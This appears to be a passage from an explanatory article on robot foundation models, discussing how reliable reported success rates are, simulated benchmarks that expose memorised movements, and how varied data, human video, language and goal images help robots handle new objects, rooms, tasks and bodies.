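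GEN-1's longest runs show that its reliability varies between tasks. It packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, which a robot with a 99 per cent success rate would do in about one of every 70 million tries. Unless the company counted generously, GEN-1's true success rate on that task is probably at least 99.8 per cent. Its run of 86 folded T-shirts is weaker evidence, because a robot with a 99 per cent success rate would do that in about two of every five tries. According to The Robot Report, Generalist AI says GEN-1 can't do every task and that some jobs need a success rate above 99 per cent.

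### What outside checks show

Nearly all of these results come from the organisations that built the models. Dyna designed, ran and scored its own tests and has released neither the model nor the data. However, 27 of the 39 tasks in a separate test come from a public dataset, so others could repeat part of it. Xiaomi has released its model and test programs. Results from fewer trials are also less reliable. AgiBot's average is based on 1,000 trials, so chance should move it by only about 3 points, but a success rate of 50 per cent from 20 trials of a single task could easily be off by 20 points.

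Shared benchmarks make comparisons fairer, even when companies run the tests themselves. RoboDojo is a simulated benchmark with over 40 tasks that test precision, memory and long sequences of actions. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports an average success rate of only 13.9 per cent, the best among the ten models it compares. The finished model from Ma and colleagues scored 14.2 per cent after pretraining on half as many hours of data, all of it human video. Two of the strongest published training methods still fail about six times out of seven on a test that neither team designed around its own robot.

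Extra data sometimes makes no difference or makes results worse. *UniWAM* reports that adding human video to an equal amount of robot data made results worse when the collections were small, and began to help only at about 1,000 hours. Generalist AI combined two kinds of recordings from the same supplier and got a prediction error about 3 per cent higher than with either kind alone, though the mixture did better on another measure. In AgiBot's tests, the robots failed all 240 attempts to work a zip, however much data they were trained on. The whole collection contained only 16.4 hours of work with zips, so the larger training sets added very little data on that task.

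Delicate work may also need different data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that handling more kinds of situations and moving more precisely are largely separate goals. For example, a robot trained on data from thousands of kitchens may recognise any mug but still put it down a centimetre from the right spot.

The most worrying independent evidence suggests that earlier models had memorised movements for particular scenes. *What Matters* (2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes models that succeeded over 90 per cent of the time on LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark. When researchers moved the objects, reworded the instructions or changed the layout, the success rate fell to zero. Some models still made grasping movements after researchers had replaced the target with something else.

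*What Matters* concludes that varied data mainly improves performance in familiar conditions, while the model's design and training matter most when conditions change. Newer experiments by Ma and colleagues suggest that data can also help when conditions change. Without human video, their model scored 88 per cent in the familiar scene but only 8 per cent when everything around the task changed. Pretraining on 50,000 hours of video raised the 8 per cent to 43 but left the familiar score almost unchanged, so a test in the familiar scene alone would have shown almost no benefit.

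## Do robots trained on more data manage tasks they were not trained on?

The experiments by Ma and colleagues tested the same job in different rooms. A robot in someone's home will also face situations that nobody demonstrated. One that has learned to put mugs away in a hundred kitchens may come across an oddly shaped mug, a new kitchen, or an owner who calls the mug "that thing I had my coffee in". The owner may ask it to rinse the mug first, which combines two skills it already has, or to descale the kettle, which it has never learned to do. The owner may also buy a new robot with longer arms and expect it to do everything the old one did.

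Difficulty increases in roughly that order, from a new object to a new body. The best models of 2026 manage many short tasks that nobody demonstrated, though less reliably than familiar ones. Longer new tasks still need coaching or fresh demonstrations. Tests in simulation suggest that some models with excellent scores had learned little more than a set of fixed movements.

### New objects and new rooms

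Robot foundation models can often recognise objects that no robot has handled, because they were first trained on pictures and text. New rooms are harder because the robot also has to reach into unfamiliar spaces. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The jobs had many stages and took 10 to 15 minutes.

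However, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found two tidying jobs that π0.5 usually failed in a home it had not seen. They had people do these jobs there while wearing cameras, then trained the model on equal parts of this video and robot recordings of similar jobs. They did the same for a set of new objects and for a new rule.

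| What was new | Job | Score without human video | Score with human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | Tidying a spice rack | 32% | 71% |
| Room | Tidying the top of a dresser | 25% | 50% |
| Objects | Clearing kitchen tools from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Rule | Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

These gains took only three to five hours of video per job. In the egg test, the robot could already pick up eggs and put them in cartons, but it placed them at random until the video taught it the rule for placing them. The model learned how to grip from robot recordings alone, because it is hard to tell from video how far a hand is open.

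Human video helped only when the model's pretraining had covered enough tasks, places and kinds of robot. Without pretraining, the model's internal activity for human hands was quite separate from its activity for robot arms, but with more varied pretraining the two overlapped. This suggests that the model had begun to represent an action the same way whether a human or a robot performs it, though the evidence is only a correlation.

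The home was also not entirely new to the model, which had trained on hours of video from it. A company could collect such video in every customer's kitchen, but a person can tidy a stranger's spice rack without three hours of preparation.

### New instructions

A robot can seem to follow instructions without using them. If every training recording of a messy table shows the rubbish going into the bin and the dishes into a tub, a model can do the job by looking at the table and ignoring the words. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) introduces a model that follows instructions more closely. When the company asked for the dishes to go in the bin and the rubbish in the tub, its older models did poorly and π0.7 did much better. π0.7 also did better with unusual requests, such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup".

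π0.7 needed help to reverse some tasks. The company had recorded robots moving food from the fridge to the microwave, but never back. To return the food to the fridge, π0.7 relied on a separate world model that generated images of how the scene should look a few seconds later, then moved to match them.

In tests at the Toyota Research Institute, described in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues gave a two-armed robot three kinds of request, with 45 trials of each. Some requests named familiar objects in the usual way, some used new wording, such as "writing tools" for pens, and some named objects that were not in the robot's own training data. Their best model completed 69.4 per cent of the work on average.

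### New combinations and new skills

Physical Intelligence also tested π0.7 on short tasks for which it had deliberately collected no data, such as spinning a desk fan or wiping a pair of headphones. The company reports success rates of 60 to 80 per cent for new tasks and for familiar tasks on an unfamiliar robot, compared with over 90 per cent for many familiar tasks.

Longer tasks were harder. When the company asked the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several such sessions, the company trained a planner on the person's instructions, and the robot could then do the job alone about as well as it had with coaching. The new data for this task consisted of sentences, which are far easier to produce than recordings of movements.

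Physical Intelligence calls this an early sign that the model recombines skills. To check, the company searched its training data for air fryers. It found two recordings of a robot closing one, plus some recordings of a different robot arm in a public dataset. The training data is too large to rule out help from other recordings. The company accepts that the model may be remixing behaviours it has seen, but argues that this is what recombination means. That is fair, since a robot that remixes well needs less new data whatever we call it. But searching the data for air fryers doesn't show how many examples of each part of the task the model needed.

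A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The company trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its robot data and another without a random fifth. Both had the same amount of data, but the one trained without the most varied data did much worse on new short tasks. So varied data helps robots with new tasks as well as new surroundings.

In Toyota's simulated tests, Lin and colleagues kept the objects and surroundings familiar and changed only the task. The robot might have to pick out the red food or use known actions in a new arrangement. Their best model succeeded in 72.6 per cent of trials across eight new tasks.

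Generalist AI's GEN-1.5, from August 2026, can learn some tasks in context. According to 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, a person performs a task once, in 3 to 12 seconds, with a pair of simple hand-held grippers. The robot then attempts the same task with the objects in different places. In another demonstration, researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana across the table and swept with it. When the researchers gave the robot a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the dustpan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl.

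The company compares the short demonstration to a reminder of something the model can almost do already. This seems right, because 12 seconds is too short to teach anyone to grasp. Like GPT-6 Astra in an unfamiliar game, GEN-1.5 needs little new-task data because it has a great deal of lifetime data. The banana result shows that the robot can do the task, but doesn't measure how often it would succeed with other objects.

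### How many demonstrations does pretraining save?

Companies still collect demonstrations for jobs that a robot must do reliably every day. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a similar routine across very different industries. A team records demonstrations, trains the model, tests it on the robot and uses the failures to decide what to record next. One company, Almond, spent four days on this before its robot could smooth the edges of small parts used in its own assembly.

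Toyota measured how much pretraining helps at this stage. Lin and colleagues credit an earlier study from the institute, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), among others, with showing that good pretraining lets a robot adapt quickly to new tasks. They used the robot recordings from that study and chose three new tasks, including putting away clean dishes. Each task had about 13 steps and took about 93 seconds, so they recorded roughly five hours of demonstrations per task, 200 in all for each.

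With these demonstrations, their best pretrained model completed 90.2 per cent of the work, over 30 trials per job. They describe this as a 42.9 per cent improvement over models trained only on one job's demonstrations. Those models scored about 47 per cent if the improvement is in percentage points, or about 63 per cent if it is relative.

Either way, the gain is large, but we can't tell from it how many demonstrations the pretraining replaced. In Ma and colleagues' simulations, 5 demonstrations after pretraining beat 50 without it, which implies that pretraining cut the number needed by more than a factor of ten, at least for those tasks.

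### A new body

A robot with different arms can't simply copy recorded movements, even for a familiar job. Physical Intelligence recorded people folding laundry with a small pair of lightweight robot arms, then tested whether its model π0.7 could fold T-shirts with two large industrial arms, for which the model had no folding data. Operators of the small arms often tilt the gripper and press the cloth against the table. π0.7 instead gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the large arms better.

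The company gave the same test to ten of its most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice controlling robots remotely but had never folded a shirt with the large arms. They succeeded in 80.6 per cent of 30 trials without any warm-up. π0.7 succeeded 80 per cent of the time with the help of pictures from the world model. With only 30 trials, chance could easily shift the operators' result by 14 points, so the true rates may not be so close.

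This is an unusually fair comparison of sample efficiency on a new task, because both the people and the model had plenty of practice folding with other arms but none with this task. It also partly supports Patel's claim that people quickly learn to operate unfamiliar robots, though these people were experts.

The result shows that the order of difficulty is only rough. For π0.7, a familiar task with a robot body new to that task was easier than a long, new task with a familiar body. The training data included recordings of folding and some of the large arms doing other things, so the model only had to combine the two. The data contained almost nothing about air fryers.

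### Memorised movements

The developers chose the tasks in most of these tests. Other researchers have tested in simulation whether robot models can adapt, and the results are worse. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), which reported the collapse on the LIBERO benchmark described in the previous section, tested three well-known models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 trials per task. The models failed almost completely, even on changed tasks made up entirely of parts that had appeared in training.

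Suppose the task is to pick up a bowl. A model can learn to find the bowl and move the hand to it, or it can learn to recognise the scene and repeat the movement from the demonstrations. Both methods work on the standard LIBERO test, which puts the bowl close to where it was in training. If someone moves the bowl across the table, only the first method works, because a model that has memorised the movement will reach for the place where the bowl used to be.

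Several other signs suggest that the models memorised movements. Some models grasped at targets that were no longer there and gave the same output when researchers scrambled the words of the instruction. *What Matters* also reports that models failed from the first moment of a trial, before small errors could build up.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) separates seven kinds of change. The table gives its results for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, and results for a newer model, LaST0, from *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

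| What changes | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | LaST0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% | 80.2% |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% | 36.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| Light | 8.1% | 88.7% | 86.5% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| Noise in the camera image | 15.2% | 75.8% | 77.5% |
| Layout of the objects | 28.5% | 74.2% | 68.8% |
| All tests | 15.6% | 69.6% | 73.2% |

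The newer models cope well with changes in how the scene looks, but not with changes in where the robot's arm starts. Even the best model in this comparison, MemoryVLA, succeeded only 50.2 per cent of the time when the arm's starting position changed. The models may have memorised movements, which would explain this because the same movements end in the wrong place if the arm starts somewhere else.

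The totals can make a model look more adaptable than it is. Changes to the camera, wording, light, background or image noise do not alter the correct movement. According to the breakdown in *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), these make up 6,955 of the 10,030 tests, or 69 per cent. A model could score 69 per cent by recognising every task and replaying the right movement, without adapting it.

A higher total does require some adaptation. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a score of 84.6 per cent for π0.5. Even if π0.5 passed all 6,955 of those tests, it must also have passed about half of the tests in which the arm or the objects had moved. Yet it failed on LIBERO-PRO. Perhaps LIBERO-PRO moves the objects further, and π0.5 can adjust a movement it has learned but can't produce a very different one.

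The wording scores are also hard to interpret. A score of 80 per cent may mean that the model can handle paraphrased instructions, or that it doesn't use the instructions at all, in which case a paraphrase makes no difference. *LIBERO-PRO*'s changes to the task itself are a better test, because the right movement then depends on the words.

More varied training data helps to some extent. In *MemoryVLA++* (2026), training on examples of the seven kinds of change raised a model's total score from 73.1 to 82.7 per cent. A model's design can matter even more. OpenVLA-OFT uses the same pretrained model as OpenVLA and differs mainly in how it produces movements, but scored 54 points higher.

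All these tests took place in simulation. *What Matters* reports that a similar benchmark, with 14 kinds of change, gave results that tracked those of real robots. It also notes that laboratories struggle to reproduce each other's trials on real robots, and that outsiders cannot check some companies' results on their own machines. The most encouraging evidence so far comes from developers testing their own robots, so it is less independent than the evidence from simulators.

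### Attaching the movement to the object

Memorising movements is not always a mistake. It works well if the robot remembers each movement in relation to the object instead of the room. Di Palo and Johns (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Retrieval, Alignment, and Replay in Manipulation*, built a robot that does this in three stages. When it meets a mug, it first searches its demonstrations for one with a similar object. It then moves its hand to the same position relative to the mug as in that demonstration:

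new hand position = new mug position + (recorded hand position − recorded mug position)

A matching rule handles rotation. Finally, the robot replays the recorded action, such as closing the gripper and lifting.

An ordinary imitation model has to learn from examples that if the mug is 20 centimetres further left, the hand should be too. Engineers built that rule into this one. If a mug can stand in 100 places and point in 12 directions, the rule lets one demonstration cover all 1,200 situations. This is the same kind of state abstraction that let the delivery robot ignore the lights.

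*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025) used 3,450 trials on a real robot to compare a single network that learns the whole task with systems that handle approaching the object and acting on it separately. With fewer than 10 demonstrations per task, separating the two steps made learning about ten times as data-efficient. For both steps, retrieving a similar demonstration worked better than training a network to imitate demonstrations.

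The final system, MT3, can learn an everyday task from one demonstration and apply it to new objects of the same kind. A person taught it 1,000 tasks in under 24 hours, an average of at most about 86 seconds per task. Ordinary imitation learning often needs hundreds of demonstrations per task. With 200 demonstrations per task at the same pace, teaching 1,000 tasks would take 4,800 hours, or 600 eight-hour working days.

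The tenfold saving applies only when demonstrations are scarce, and a large network trained on hundreds of demonstrations might do as well. The method also has the usual weakness of a fixed abstraction. A robot that replays a recorded action can't respond if the lid sticks halfway, and a crumpled shirt has no single position for the hand to line up with. A model like π0.7 therefore seems more promising for folding laundry, although it needs far more lifetime data.

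### Language, video and a shared action format

Engineers can't write a rule for every job, so most developers hope that models will learn reusable abstractions from other kinds of data. Lin and colleagues tested this by training 89 models and running 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials. Their baseline model learned only from 523 hours of recordings from Toyota's robots, covering 403 tasks. They then added other kinds of data, one at a time, and measured the effect.

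None of the added data made a statistically significant difference on familiar tasks. For new tasks and unfamiliar requests, the most useful additions all contained language: ordinary pictures with text, and written descriptions of the robot's movements and of videos of people. Recordings from other robots also helped, and combining all of these helped most.

Language may help because a phrase like "pick up the cup" covers thousands of movements and leaves out their details. Keeping its earlier knowledge also helped the model. Training on robot recordings alone damaged what it knew about pictures and words, but mixing in other data prevented this.

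But language gives a robot little information about how to move. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a system in which a planner turns every request into standard short commands, so new wording never reaches the part that controls the arm. That part still adapts poorly when objects are in unfamiliar places. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, points out that instructions also leave out details of what people want. "Put away the groceries" doesn't specify where the milk goes or which way the labels should face. He thinks a single demonstration would specify the task much better, which is why he finds results like GEN-1.5's promising.

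Giving all robots a common code for movements didn't work at Toyota. One code compressed movements with almost no loss of detail, and models trained on it did worse on new tasks. Lin and colleagues suggest that it pushed the model towards exact movements instead of general features. That code kept too much detail to serve as an abstraction. But a much more compact code brought no significant benefit either, so leaving out detail is not enough to make a code useful.

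The Toyota researchers also tried codes that a network had learned from videos of people. These helped when there was little robot data, but the benefit shrank as the robot data grew. Kareer and colleagues used human video very differently, which may explain why their gains seem to conflict with this result. They tracked the position of each hand in space, so that human and robot movements had nearly the same format, and they filmed exactly the rooms, objects and rules that they later tested. The Toyota researchers used general collections of video and didn't track hands like this.

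Video prediction helps most clearly when it gives the robot a picture of its goal. The world model's pictures improved π0.7's folding on the large arms and its reversed kitchen job. *Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction* describes PsiBorg, a model that uses a single network to predict both video and movements. Given a picture of the goal, PsiBorg estimates how long reaching it will take, then chooses its next movements. Its developers found that the estimate greatly improved those movements. A picture of the goal shows where everything should end up without specifying how any particular arm should get it there, so robots with different bodies can use the same picture.
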